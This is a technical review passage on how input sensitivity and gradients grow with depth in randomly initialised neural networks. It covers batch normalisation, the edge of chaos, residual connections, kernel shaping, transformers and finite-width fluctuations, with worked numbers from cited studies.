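Labatie's theorem describes what happens once the signal has concentrated, but not why the signal concentrates. Nachum, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Batch Normalization Decomposed*, offer a likely mechanism. They studied random ReLU networks that subtract the batch mean but do not rescale. In every batch they tried, all the inputs but one eventually collapsed into a tight cluster. The remaining input, typically the one with the largest norm, moved far away from the cluster in a perpendicular direction.

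Suppose that, in one unit, n − 1 inputs have nearly the same pre-activation and one differs from them by D. The batch mean then lies D/n from the cluster, on the side of the stray input. If the stray input is above the mean, then once the mean is subtracted, ReLU passes on the stray input's value of D(1 − 1/n) and sets the whole cluster to zero. If it is below, ReLU sets it to zero and passes on the cluster's value of D/n. About half the units are of each kind. The stray input and the cluster are active in different units, so they are perpendicular, and the cluster's values are n − 1 times smaller. Nachum and colleagues prove that, with suitably scaled random weights, this arrangement persists on average from layer to layer. Their proof that it emerges from other starting points covers only a simplified model, in which each unit copies one unit of the layer below with a plus or minus sign.

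When a unit gives one input in a batch a different value from all the others, rescaling the unit to unit variance produces the heaviest-tailed distribution possible. In a batch of 64, that input has a value of 7.9 and the others have −0.13, or the same values with the signs reversed. All the signal variance lies along one line.

With the rescaling step included, as in ordinary batch normalisation, the collapse is slower and less complete. After 30 layers, two inputs were typically about 75 degrees apart. Most units still barely responded to most inputs, which fits the heavy tails in Labatie's networks.

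### The growth rate at infinite width

Yang and colleagues calculated how fast gradients grow in fully connected networks of infinite width at initialisation. They assume that, deep in the network, all inputs in a batch have the same length and every pair is at the same angle. Like earlier mean-field work, they also assume that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass. Simulations of 200 networks of width 1,000 matched the predictions closely.

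When the batch is very large, the rate for ReLU follows from the coefficient of a single ReLU. The normalised values z then follow a standard normal distribution, and each normalisation brings the signal variance back to 1. The squared length of a perturbation therefore grows at every layer by the square of that coefficient,

(1/2) ÷ (1/2 − 1/(2π)) = π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.467.

Its length grows by √1.467 ≈ 1.211 per layer, the activation factor for normally distributed values. The normalisation factor is 1 in this limit.

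Over 50 layers, the perturbation's squared length grows by a factor of 1.467⁵⁰, or about 210 million, and its length by a factor of about 14,500. Normalisation holds the signal variance constant, so S_l grows by the same factor as the perturbation, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls by about 83 decibels. Philipp and Carbonell measured a coefficient of 7,376 for 48-layer batch-normalised ReLU networks, which is close to this rate.

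Changing the activation function cannot bring the factor below 1. Without normalisation, the constant part of the activation function, the degree-0 term of its Hermite expansion, can reduce χ_1 to 1 or lower. Yang and colleagues use a related set of polynomials, suited to batches of finite size B, in which a component of degree n multiplies the squared gradient by n(n + B − 3)/(B − 3). The network's growth rate is the average of these factors, weighted by each component's share of the variance. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean, which removes the degree-0 component. Every remaining component has a factor greater than 1, so the average exceeds 1 for any activation function that is not constant.

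Growth is slowest with a linear activation function, where squared length grows by a factor of (B − 2)/(B − 3) per layer. Normalisation is then the only source of growth, and Labatie's convexity argument explains the formula. After the mean is subtracted, the B values of a unit vary along B − 1 independent directions, so k = B − 1 and k/(k − 2) becomes (B − 1)/(B − 3). Labatie holds the batch's mean and standard deviation fixed, whereas Yang and colleagues also differentiate through them. Normalisation then cancels any perturbation that only rescales the unit's values. This removes one of the B − 1 directions and multiplies the factor by (B − 2)/(B − 1), which gives Yang and colleagues' rate of (B − 2)/(B − 3).

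| Batch size | Linear: squared length, per layer | Linear: length over 50 layers | ReLU: squared length, per layer | ReLU: length over 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.200 | × 95 | 1.788 | × 2.0 million |
| 16 | 1.077 | × 6.4 | 1.590 | × 108,000 |
| 64 | 1.016 | × 1.5 | 1.493 | × 22,500 |
| Very large | 1 | × 1 | 1.467 | × 14,500 |

Small batches make the explosion much worse. Large batches almost cure it for linear networks but hardly help ReLU networks.

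Yang and colleagues also passed two batches through the same linear network. Each batch had 64 points arranged in a circle, and only one point differed between them. The batches were almost perfectly correlated at the input but quickly became uncorrelated with depth, because the one changed point alters the mean and standard deviation that normalise all the others. Yang and colleagues prove that batches lose correlation exponentially with depth for any activation function, again most slowly for a linear one.

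Their assumption of equal lengths seems to conflict with the concentrated signals in Labatie's networks, but batch size may explain the difference. In their theory, differences in length between the inputs of a batch shrink with depth in ReLU networks, but more slowly for larger batches. Their formula gives a factor of 0.965 per layer for a batch of 64, so the differences take about 28 layers to fall by a factor of 2.7. For a batch of 1,024, the same decline takes about 450 layers. Real networks also have finite width, so their random weights create new differences at every layer. Labatie's networks normalised over 16,384 values, so the pull towards equal lengths was probably too weak to prevent concentration. If so, the rate of 1.467 is a good guide for networks of moderate depth, but sensitivity can grow faster in very deep ones.

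### What happens when training starts

In experiments from 2019, Yang and colleagues trained batch-normalised ReLU networks of width 384 on MNIST for 10 passes through the data, using ordinary gradient descent on small batches. Networks deeper than about 50 layers could not be trained, whatever the batch size. The trainable region was nearly the same with another optimiser, RMSProp, and on CIFAR-10 with 50 passes. It also stayed the same when they fixed the batch at 1,000 images and computed the normalisation statistics over smaller groups.

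In experiments, networks stopped being trainable at a depth of about 16ξ, where ξ is the number of layers over which the squared gradient grows by a factor of 2.7. For ReLU with large batches, ξ is about 2.6 layers, so the limit is about 42 layers. The theory predicts ξ, but the multiple of 16 is a fit to the experiments.

It is more surprising that networks of 10 to 50 layers train at all, since at the predicted ReLU rate the gradients of a 50-layer network differ by a factor of more than 10,000 between the first and the last layer. Yang and colleagues recorded the gradients during the first 10 steps and found that a single step removed most of this difference. This happens, again, because normalisation cancels the scale of the weights. If a layer's weights become 100 times larger, the network computes the same function, but the gradient with respect to those weights becomes 100 times smaller.

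Suppose the step size is 0.1 and two layers both have weights of length 1. The gradient has length 1,000 in the early layer and 1 in the late layer. Because the scale of the weights does not affect the output, each gradient is perpendicular to its weights. After one step, the early weights therefore have length √(1 + 100²), or about 100, and the late weights have length 1.005. If nothing else changes, the next gradients are 10 and 0.995, so the ratio between them has fallen from 1,000 to about 10.

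The same mechanism explains why deeper networks fail. The early layer's second step is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is 1 per cent of the length of its weights, compared with 10 per cent in the late layer. If the first gradient had been a million, the weights would have grown to 100,000, and the second step would change them by only 0.001 per cent. The early layers of a very deep network therefore make one huge random jump and then barely move. Yang and colleagues think this is the main way the explosion prevents training beyond 50 layers, apart from numerical overflow.

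In a 19-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, they found that the gradients, measured relative to the weights, were about equal in all layers after 10 passes through the data. In *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks*, Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2024) later modelled how the expected sizes of weights and gradients evolve. They prove that with a constant learning rate, the effective learning rates of the layers become equal over time despite the initial explosion. They identify a critical learning rate beyond which the differences between layers widen.

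None of this measures sensitivity to the input. Scaling up the weights of a normalised layer does not change the network's function, so it does not change S_l. The first step can therefore change S_l only by changing the direction of the weights, and we cannot determine that effect from the gradient sizes.

Yang and colleagues extended the trainable depth by making the activation functions more nearly linear at initialisation. For tanh, they reduced the scale of the normalised values. For ReLU, they started the trainable shift above zero, so that most values fall on the straight part of the function. With a shift of 2 and a large batch, the mean-field formula predicts that a perturbation's squared length grows by a factor of 1.018 per layer, so the perturbation becomes only 1.5 times as long over 50 layers. Raising ε from its usual value of about 0.00001 to about 1 also made very deep networks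 trainable, because a large ε limits how much normalisation can enlarge a weak signal.

### Batch normalisation with bounded gradients

The proof that gradients must explode assumes normally distributed weights. In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023) constructed a batch-normalised network whose gradients stay bounded at any depth. Its weight matrices are instead random and orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. The activation functions are linear, and the batch size equals the width d.

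This helps because, by Labatie's argument, normalisation amplifies noise only when some units receive more signal than others. With normally distributed weights, this happens even if the signal is spread perfectly evenly, because the units' random weight vectors vary in length. With orthogonal weights and a perfectly even signal, every unit receives the same amount, and normalisation changes nothing.

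Meterez and colleagues measure how even the signal is with the isometry gap. If X is the d-by-d matrix with one column for each input in the batch, the gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the eigenvalues of XᵀX. It is zero when all inputs are perpendicular and have equal length, and infinite when the inputs are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. For a batch of two inputs where XᵀX has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 0.14.

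The proof has two steps:

1. The expected gap shrinks exponentially with depth, at a rate that depends on the width and on the gap at the input.
2. The logarithm of the gradient is at most the sum of the layers' contributions. The rotations contribute nothing. Once the gap is small, a normalisation layer contributes at most 2√(d × gap), so the contributions shrink exponentially too and their sum stays finite.

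The result is an upper bound on the expected logarithm of the gradient norm, proportional to d⁵, where d is the width, and independent of depth. The bound is very loose. At a width of 100, d⁵ is ten billion, so the bound alone cannot rule out gradients too large for any computer to represent. The CIFAR-10 experiment is stronger evidence for practical networks, because its gradients stayed flat with depth for orthogonal weights but grew exponentially for normally distributed ones.

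Orthogonal weights prevent exploding gradients only if the inputs are linearly independent. When Meterez and colleagues repeated some images within a batch, the gradients exploded despite the orthogonal weights. In a linear network, the representations of dependent inputs stay dependent at every depth. But the slightest change that makes the inputs independent drives their deep representations towards being perpendicular, so a tiny difference at the input causes a large one at the output. The two nearly identical circles of Yang and colleagues are another case, since that network also had orthogonal weights and almost all 64 points lay in a single plane.

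Ordinary image batches meet the condition only up to a certain size. Meterez and colleagues drew 100 random batches of each size from four datasets and computed their rank, the number of linearly independent images. Batches of up to 64 images always had full rank, and batches of 128 almost always did. For CIFAR-10, the average rank was 221 for batches of 256 and 204 for batches of 512.

The theorem also leaves out the subtraction of the mean. Subtracting the mean would make each unit's values sum to zero over the batch, so the samples would be linearly dependent and the bound would be infinite. In experiments with linear activations, gradients stayed bounded with or without the subtraction.

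A more serious limitation is that the activation function is linear. With the fixed batch statistics used after training, such a network computes a linear function of its input. Nonlinear activation functions disturb the even spread of the signal at every layer, and Meterez and colleagues found that the exponential growth then returns.

They remedy this in tanh and sine networks by replacing φ(z) with φ(αz) and reducing the gain α with depth. Both functions are nearly linear close to zero, so a small gain makes a layer nearly linear. They measured how fast the logarithm of the gradient grew per layer in 1,000-layer networks, and found that the rate followed a power of the gain. They then chose gains that keep the sum of the rates finite. If the rate were proportional to α², for example, a gain of 1/l at layer l would give rates proportional to 1/l², whose sum never exceeds 1.65 times the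 first term. A gain of 1/√l would give rates proportional to 1/l, whose sum keeps growing with depth.

With this shaping and orthogonal weights, they trained networks of width 100 and up to 1,000 layers on CIFAR-10, using plain gradient descent on batches of 100 images. Training accuracy depended little on depth. The tanh and sine networks did much better than linear ones, so the shaped layers kept useful nonlinearity. The theorem does not cover these networks, and the gains come from a fit to measured growth rates. Under the rule, most layers of a very deep network are almost linear, so each added layer contributes less nonlinearity.

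## Which designs replace exponential growth with slow growth?

Sensitivity grows exponentially when every layer multiplies it by about the same factor above 1. If the factor approaches 1 with depth, sensitivity grows more slowly, and how fast the factor approaches 1 determines the growth law. Researchers have slowed the growth by tuning the random weights, adding skip connections or reshaping the activation functions. The theory concerns networks at initialisation, though several of the studies also trained their networks.

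### The edge of chaos

At the edge of chaos, where χ_1 equals 1, a small perturbation keeps its length from layer to layer in a wide network. S_l still rises, because the differences between inputs shrink. Write ε for 1 − c, where c is the correlation between two inputs. With χ_1 = 1, Caesar's expansion becomes

ε_l ≈ ε_(l−1) − κ ε_(l−1)², with κ = ½ q* χ_2,

where q* is the settled signal size and χ_2 = σ_w² E[φ″²] reflects the curvature of the activation function. Taking reciprocals turns this into a simple addition:

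1/ε_l ≈ 1/ε_(l−1) + κ.

After l layers, therefore, ε_l ≈ ε_0 / (1 + κ ε_0 l). The signal variance is q*ε_l and the perturbation variance is constant, so

S_l = √(ε_0 / ε_l) ≈ √(1 + κ ε_0 l).

For smooth activation functions, S_l thus grows like the square root of depth. The erf network reaches the edge of chaos at a bias variance of 0.184, where κ is 0.4. The table shows what happens to uncorrelated inputs in this network and in the same network without biases, which is chaotic.

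| Layer | Signal variance as a share of signal size | S_l at the edge, full correlation map | S_l at the edge, √(1 + 0.4l) | S_l without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.255 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 0.053 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 162 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 26,000 |
| 200 | 0.013 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 690 million |

By layer 200, only 1.3 per cent of the signal's mean square distinguishes one input from another. An activation function that is closer to a straight line slows this loss. *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks* (Singh and Singh, 2026) uses a critical tanh network with a bias variance of 0.05. Its values for q* and χ_2 give κ = 0.16, so S_l grows like 0.40√l, compared with 0.63√l for the erf network. Weaker biases would reduce κ further, but the layers would then be almost linear and each would add little.

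The edge is also narrow. If χ_1 is 1.01 instead of 1, a perturbation becomes 145 times as long over 1,000 layers. Deeper networks need their weight variance to match the critical value more precisely, and that value shifts slightly at finite width.

### Higher derivatives at the edge of chaos

The edge of chaos stabilises only the first derivative of the output with respect to the input. Singh and Singh examined the second and third derivatives in networks whose input is a single number x. If h is a unit's pre-activation, the second derivative of φ(h) is

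φ″(h) · (h′)² + φ′(h) · h″,

where h′ and h″ are the derivatives of h with respect to x. The second term passes on the second derivative from the layer below, and the first term creates a new contribution from the curvature of φ. Let v_1 and v_2 be the variances of the first and second derivatives over random networks. In a wide network whose signal size has settled, the cross terms cancel and

v_2 at layer l = χ_1 v_2 + 3χ_2 v_1²,

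with v_1 and v_2 on the right taken at layer l − 1. The 3 comes from the fourth moment of a normal distribution. At χ_1 = 1, v_1 is constant, so every layer adds the same amount and v_2 grows linearly with depth. The variance of the third derivative grows quadratically, because each layer's addition to it contains v_2.

Poole and colleagues followed a circle of inputs through the layers of a network. At the edge of chaos, the circle's image keeps its length, but by their curvature rule its squared curvature rises by 3χ_2 per layer. In the critical erf network this is 2.4 per layer, so after 50 layers the image is 11 times as sharply curved as the original circle and makes about 11 full turns, compared with 528 in the chaotic network.

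Singh and Singh simulated tanh networks 65,536 units wide and 256 layers deep. The variance of the second derivative rose by 0.172 per layer, compared with a predicted 0.170, and the variance of the third derivative matched the predicted quadratic curve to within error bars.

Tuning the weights cannot remove this growth, because the second derivative grows exponentially when χ_1 > 1 and the first derivative shrinks toward zero when χ_1 < 1. Networks with piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU, avoid the growth only because their second derivative is zero almost everywhere.

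The growth matters for physics-informed networks, whose training error measures how well the output satisfies a differential equation, such as the heat equation, which contains a second derivative in space. It also matters for explicit score matching, a method of fitting probability distributions that uses second derivatives. It is not a problem for an ordinary classifier, whose error depends only on its outputs. The study covers only initialisation and did not test whether the growth slows training.

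### Skip connections

In a residual network, each block of layers computes an output from its input, and a skip connection carries the input past the block unchanged to be added to that output. Labatie proved that in such a network S_l follows a power law in the number of blocks l if the blocks' output variances and their layers' growth factors stay within fixed bounds.

To simplify the argument, let the input and every block's output have the same signal variance v, and let each layer inside a block multiply normalised sensitivity by a. Let r be the ratio of perturbation variance to signal variance in the sum that enters block l.

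1. The blocks have independent random weights with mean zero, so their outputs are uncorrelated and their variances add. The total that enters block l consists of the input and l − 1 block outputs, so its signal variance is l·v.
2. Block l has H layers, each of which multiplies the ratio by a². Its output therefore has signal variance v and ratio a^(2H) r.
3. After the addition, the ratio is the weighted average (l·r + a^(2H) r) / (l + 1), which equals r · (1 + (a^(2H) − 1)/(l + 1)).

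A block's output is thus one part in l + 1 of the new total, and its amplification counts only in that proportion. Adding up the logarithms of these factors gives

S_l ∝ l^τ, with τ = (a^(2H) − 1)/2.

For a = 1.1 and H = 2, a⁴ is 1.464 and the exponent τ is 0.23. For 500 blocks, the power law gives a growth factor of 500^0.23, or about 4.2, and multiplying the 500 factors exactly gives 3.7. A plain network of the same depth, 1,000 layers, would multiply S_l by 1.1^1000, or about 10⁴¹.

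Sensitivity still grows exponentially inside each block, so longer blocks make the network much more sensitive. At the batch-normalised ReLU rate of a = 1.211, 500 blocks of two layers give an S_l of about 24, while the same 1,000 layers arranged as 250 blocks of four give about 2,900.

In the same 2019 study, Labatie repeated the simulation of untrained batch-normalised networks with skip connections, using 500 blocks of two layers. S_l followed a power law with the exponent that the formula gives for the measured average growth per layer. The signal kept varying along many directions and the normalised values stayed close to normally distributed, so the signal did not develop the concentration that accelerates the explosion in plain batch-normalised networks. Labatie notes that the 500 blocks behaved much like the first 15 or so layers of the plain network. At a growth factor of 1.211 per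 layer, 15 layers give an S_l of about 18, which is close to the calculated 24.

### Residual networks without normalisation

Labatie's theorem requires bounded block outputs but not batch normalisation itself. In a ReLU network without normalisation, a block's output grows with its input, so each block's share of the total never shrinks.

In *Mean Field Residual Networks*, Yang and Schoenholz (2017) derived growth rates for fully connected residual networks without normalisation. With ReLU, the signal size and the squared gradient both grow by a factor of 1 + ½σ_v²σ_w² per block, where σ_v² and σ_w² set the variances of the block's two weight matrices. At σ_v² = 1.5 and σ_w² = 1.69, the factor is 2.27, and the values overflowed after about 100 layers.

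As in plain ReLU networks, this common factor cancels in S_l, which then depends only on how the inputs' directions converge. Yang and Schoenholz show that the gap between 1 and the correlation of two inputs shrinks like 1/l². Their results imply that S_l grows about linearly with depth, as in a plain ReLU network with inputs of equal length.

For tanh, each block's output is bounded, so the signal variance grows only linearly with depth. As it grows, most units in the deep blocks get large pre-activations and saturate. Only units with pre-activations near zero pass on a perturbation, and the fraction of such units falls like 1/√l. In the simplest version of the network, the squared length of the perturbation grows like exp(1.06 σ_w √l), a stretched exponential that is slower than any exponential but faster than any power of l. Because the signal variance is only linear in l, S_l also grows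 faster than any power of l.

These growth laws have a common form. If layer or block l multiplies the squared length of a perturbation by 1 + g_l, the total factor is roughly the exponential of the sum of the g_l. The faster g_l declines with depth, the more slowly that sum grows. The table shows how much longer the perturbation becomes if g_l starts at 0.2.

| g_l | Where it occurs | After 100 layers | After 1,000 layers | Growth law |
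|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Chaotic or batch-normalised plain networks | × 9,100 | × 4 × 10³⁹ | Exponential |
| 0.2/√l | Residual tanh networks without normalisation | × 6.1 | × 450 | Stretched exponential |
| 0.2/l | Residual networks with normalised blocks | × 1.7 | × 2.1 | Power law |
| 0.2/L, with L the total depth | Residual networks with scaled-down blocks | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | Bounded |

At the edge of chaos, sensitivity also grows as a power law of depth, but because the signal shrinks while the perturbation stays the same size. The ratio of perturbation variance to signal variance rises by a factor of about 1 + 1/l per layer for smooth activation functions and 1 + 2/l for ReLU, so S_l grows in proportion to √l and l, respectively.

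Yang and Schoenholz also trained grids of these networks on MNIST. For tanh, deeper networks needed smaller initial weights. The largest weight variance that still gave the best test accuracy followed the curve σ_w²L = 170 in one architecture and σ_w²L = 145 in another. This fits the theory, in which gradient growth depends on σ_w√L. For ReLU, the best accuracy came just below the depth at which the numbers overflowed, so minimising gradient growth would have meant picking the wrong networks. They conclude that the best initial variance of a residual network depends on its depth, so a fixed rule such as He initialisation cannot be optimal.

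### Scaling down the blocks

Residual networks can avoid growth altogether if each of the L blocks adds only a small amount:

h_l = h_(l−1) + (1/√L) · (W_l φ(h_(l−1)) + b_l).

The random weights W_l have mean zero and are independent of everything before them, so squared lengths add. For an activation function with slope at most 1, such as tanh, each block multiplies the squared length of a perturbation by at most 1 + σ_w²/L, so L blocks multiply it by at most exp(σ_w²), however large L is. The signal variance cannot shrink, because each block adds a non-negative amount to the squared distance between two inputs. In a wide network, S_l therefore never exceeds exp(σ_w²/2), which is about 2.4 for σ_w² = 1.76.

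Singh and Singh prove that the same scaling also bounds the variance of every higher derivative, up to any fixed order, in wide networks with smooth activation functions and one-dimensional inputs. Without skip connections, at the edge of chaos, they found that the variances of the second, third and fourth derivatives were 23, 590 and 18,000 times as large in a 512-layer network as in an 8-layer one. With scaled residual blocks, they were 1.39, 1.70 and 2.22 times as large.

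The exponent of one half is a sharp threshold. Singh and Singh recount earlier work showing that, as depth increases, the signal grows without limit if the blocks are scaled larger than this, and the whole network approaches the identity map if they are scaled much smaller. Some designs instead multiply each block by a trainable number that starts at zero, so every block leaves its input unchanged at initialisation and the network gains effective depth during training.

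### Deep Kernel Shaping

*Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* develops Deep Kernel Shaping, a method that controls the correlation map of the whole network. In a standard deep network, this map becomes nearly flat. A 100-layer ReLU network, for example, maps every input correlation from −1 to 1 to an output correlation between 0.996 and 1.

Like the map of a single layer, the whole network's map is a power series whose slope at a correlation of 1 is the average degree. Suppose the map C sends uncorrelated inputs to uncorrelated outputs, so that the series has no constant term. The total weight on the nonlinear terms is then at most the slope minus 1. It follows that

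|C(c) − c| ≤ 2 · (slope at 1 − 1)

for every correlation c. Two numbers, the map's value at 0 and its slope at 1, are therefore enough to keep the whole map close to a straight line. The slope also plays the role of χ_1 for the whole network. For inputs of equal length whose correlations are not negative, the signal variance cannot shrink, so S_l is at most the square root of the slope.

To set these two numbers, the method replaces every activation function φ(x) with

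γ · (φ(αx + β) + δ).

It calculates the constants α, β, γ and δ from the structure of the whole network before training. The weights and biases could produce the same scaling and shifting, so the modified network can represent the same functions as the original.

If a network has 100 layers without skip connections and a target slope of 1.5, each layer may have a slope of 1.5^(1/100), or 1.0041, because slopes multiply along a chain of layers. The bias-free erf network has a slope of 1.226 at a signal size of 1. An α of about 0.25 lowers this to 1.0041 by narrowing the range of inputs to one where erf is nearly straight. After 100 layers, S_l is at most 1.22, instead of 26,000.

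The target should still be above 1, because at a slope of exactly 1 the map would be a straight line, and training would have to move the weights very far from their starting values before the network behaved nonlinearly. Meterez and colleagues face the same trade-off when they choose their gains.

In the 2021 experiments, plain gradient descent trained residual networks without normalisation about as fast as standard residual networks on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method worked even with the logistic sigmoid, which usually performs very badly in deep networks. When the skip connections were removed too, the networks matched the standard training speed only with stronger optimisers such as K-FAC, which estimate the curvature of the training error to choose each step. K-FAC also needed the reshaped activation functions to reach that speed. The shaped networks performed slightly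 worse on new images than standard residual networks. Slow growth of sensitivity at initialisation was therefore not enough to ensure fast training with a simple optimiser or the best final accuracy.

### Transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, processes a sequence of vectors, one for each word fragment or image patch. Each block contains an attention layer, which mixes the vectors at different positions, and a feedforward network, which acts on each position separately. Both have skip connections. Layer normalisation usually comes before both the attention layer and the feedforward network, and rescales each vector to a fixed length. Some recent designs replace layer normalisation with tanh(αh) or erf(αh), applied to each entry h, where α is a trainable number.

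Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculates the averaged partial Jacobian norm for both designs at initialisation. In both, every block adds about the same variance to the running total, so the signal size grows linearly with the number of blocks b. The designs differ in how strongly the feedforward network responds to a perturbation:

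- **Layer normalisation** divides a perturbation by the length of the vector. The extra growth per block therefore falls like 1/b, and the squared Jacobian norm follows a power law.
- **A tanh-like function** saturates for most entries but passes on perturbations in the entries near zero. The extra growth falls only like 1/√b, and the norm grows like exp(√(b/λ)), where λ depends on α and the initial weights.

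These are the same laws as for residual networks with and without normalised blocks, so attention changes the rate of growth but not its type. With layer normalisation, the power law's exponent is the feedforward network's share of the variance that each block adds, so it is at most 1. Without layer normalisation, the stretched-exponential rate has no such limit and increases with the initial weights.

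With the standard initial weights of a vision transformer, which processes images as sequences of patches, the feedforward network adds two thirds of the variance. Ignoring constant factors, the squared norm then grows like b^(2/3) over b blocks, which is about 25-fold over 128 blocks and 100-fold over 1,000. With erf and α = 1, the leading term gives growth of about 280-fold over 128 blocks and 7 million-fold over 1,000.

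Alekseev checked the full recurrences against 128-block vision transformers on images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In the middle and deep blocks, the predictions were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured norms.

The theory assumes that each position initially attends equally to all the others. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, show that this breaks down when the attention scores vary too much, because each position then attends to only a few others. For 196 unrelated positions, the number of patches in Alekseev's experiments, the threshold from their formula is a standard deviation of about 3.2 in the scores. Standard initial weights give about 0.3, so the assumption is reasonable for them. However, equal attention pulls all positions towards the same vector. Giorlandino and Goldt calculate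 how strong the skip connections must be, at a given depth, to prevent this.

The Jacobian norm is not the same as normalised sensitivity, S_l. With layer normalisation, the signal size grows at least as fast as the squared perturbation, so the perturbation does not grow relative to the signal's overall size. But S_l also depends on how far apart different inputs remain, and the theory covers only the similarity between positions within one input. That similarity tends to 1 with depth under layer normalisation, whereas it settles below 1 with a tanh-like function. Layer normalisation therefore gives the smaller Jacobian but loses more of the differences between positions, and it is still an open question which design has the lower S_l.

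Alekseev also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100, mostly for 10 to 20 epochs and with one run per setting. Those with layer normalisation learned at about the same speed at every depth tested and tolerated initial weights up to four times the standard size. Those with erf learned more slowly as depth increased, until they failed to train. With a smaller initial α, training failed only at greater depths, but α = 0.1 slowed learning substantially.

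## What changes when the network has finite width?

The growth factor χ_1 is exact only at infinite width. In a network with N units per layer, the factor varies between layers and between random draws of the weights by a relative amount of about 1/√N. The total growth is the product of these factors, so its logarithm follows a random walk across the layers. At initialisation, the total growth in a deep network can therefore be far from the infinite-width prediction.

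Caesar illustrates the effect with a toy case. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the mean squared distance over many networks stays the same at every depth. But in most networks the two factors occur about equally often, and 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the squared distance typically falls by 1 per cent every two layers. After 100 layers the median is about 0.61 times the starting value. The mean doesn't fall because 1.1 occurs more often than 0.9 in a few networks, where the distance grows a lot. For example, if 1.1 occurs in 60 of the 100 layers, the squared distance ends at 4.5 times its starting value.

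### Typical and mean growth

The same thing happens in the simplest real case, a linear network whose weights have variance 1/N. Each layer multiplies a vector's squared length by the average of N squared standard normal numbers, which has mean 1 and variance 2/N. The average logarithm of a fluctuating quantity is lower than the logarithm of its mean by about half the relative variance, so the logarithm of the squared length falls by about 1/N per layer on average. After L layers, the typical squared length is about exp(−L/N) times its initial value, while the mean is unchanged.

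For a ReLU network with He initialisation, the relative variance is 5/N and the drift is −5/(2N). How much a vector shrinks therefore depends on the average used. With 49 hidden layers of 100 units, the root-mean-square length over random networks doesn't change. The mean length falls to 0.74 times its original value, which matches Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick's formula, and the median falls to 0.54 times.

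### Signal and noise in plain ReLU networks

Labatie proved that the signal and the noise both follow such a walk in ReLU networks of bounded width with He initialisation, whether fully connected or convolutional. Let q be the mean square of a layer's values. After l layers,

ln q_l = ln q_0 − l·m + √l·s,

where m lies between two small positive constants, and s is random with mean zero and bounded variance. The mean square of the perturbation obeys a formula of the same form. The theorem sets aside a rare event that includes networks in which a whole layer outputs zero. Its probability is 2^(−N) per layer, which for 200 layers of width 128 adds up to less than 10⁻³⁶.

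Labatie (2019) sampled 10,000 random convolutional networks with 200 layers of 128 channels and passed 1,024 CIFAR-10 images through each. At layers 50, 100, 150 and 200, the logarithms of the signal and the noise were both close to normally distributed. Their means fell slowly with depth and their variances rose slowly. Wider networks showed the same pattern, but the means and variances changed more slowly.

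If a logarithm is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the quantity itself is lognormal with mean exp(μ + σ²/2). He initialisation keeps this mean constant, so the fall in μ has to offset the rise in σ². As σ² rises, the distribution's tail becomes heavier. The kurtosis, which is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance, is 3 for a normal distribution. Labatie's formula gives about 114 for a lognormal distribution with σ² equal to 1. Pre-activations in a very deep network are therefore far from normally distributed over random networks, and the usual mean-field picture fails. Labatie's rule for the growth of S_l in one layer still holds, because it requires only that each layer is wide, however deep the network.

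Grzejdziak-Zdziarski, Tax and Loog (2026), in *The Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the kurtosis of the outputs grows without limit with depth in any fully connected network with He initialisation and bounded width. For normally distributed weights, their recursion multiplies the kurtosis by 1 + 5/N at each layer of width N. At width 128, a kurtosis of 3 becomes about 6,400 after 200 layers. The variance over all possible random draws stays constant because some outputs become larger as they become rarer, but almost every output shrinks towards zero, and so does the variance in any finite sample.

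In a ReLU network this shrinkage is less harmful than it sounds, because S_l does not depend on the scale of the weights. Caesar's training runs fit this. Raising the weight variance from 2 to 2.08, which keeps the typical signal constant at width 64, did not help 96-layer ReLU networks on MNIST, which reached 48 per cent test accuracy, against 49 per cent with He initialisation.

### The drift in a tanh network

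Rescaling does not cancel in a tanh network, where the weight variance decides between order and chaos. Caesar's paper, published in November 2026, calculates the walk for such networks. To first order, the squared distance between two nearby inputs grows in one layer by the factor

σ_w² · (1/N) Σ_j φ′(z_j)² η_j²,

where z_j is the pre-activation of unit j and η_j is the difference between the two inputs at that unit, scaled to unit variance. Taking the logarithm and averaging over random networks gives

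drift per layer = ln χ_1 + a_1/N, variance per layer = b_1/N.

Both a_1 and b_1 are averages that depend on the activation function and the settled signal size q*. At infinite width the corrections disappear, and only the straight line of mean-field theory remains.

The largest part of a_1 is

−½ ( 3 E[φ′⁴] / E[φ′²]² − 1 ).

This is again half the relative variance of an average over N units, with a minus sign. The 3 is the average fourth power of a standard normal variable. Because E[φ′⁴] ≥ E[φ′²]², this part is at most −1 for every activation function. It equals −1 for a linear network and −2.5 for ReLU.

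The rest of a_1 comes from two smaller effects. At finite width the perturbation is partly aligned with the signal, and the signal size fluctuates around q*. Both change the slopes that multiply the perturbation. For tanh at a bias variance of 0.05, on the infinite-width edge of chaos, a_1 is −1.68 in total and b_1 is 3.99.

Caesar checked these formulas with a simulation that draws each layer's pre-activations directly, without weight matrices. This works at any width because the pre-activations are exactly normal given the previous layer's values. At widths 64 and 256, the simulated drift agreed with the formula to within about 2 per cent for settled signal sizes from 0.02 to 1.

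In a separate test, Caesar checked whether the drift describes the many inputs that pass through a single network. The test sent 200 pairs of nearby inputs through each of 1,000 tanh networks with 200 layers of width 64. The logarithm of the squared distance changed by −5.29 on average, compared with a predicted −5.24, and 93 per cent of the pairs moved closer together. About two fifths of the variance was common to all pairs in the same network. The rest differed from pair to pair, so no single number describes how a given network changes the distance between nearby inputs.

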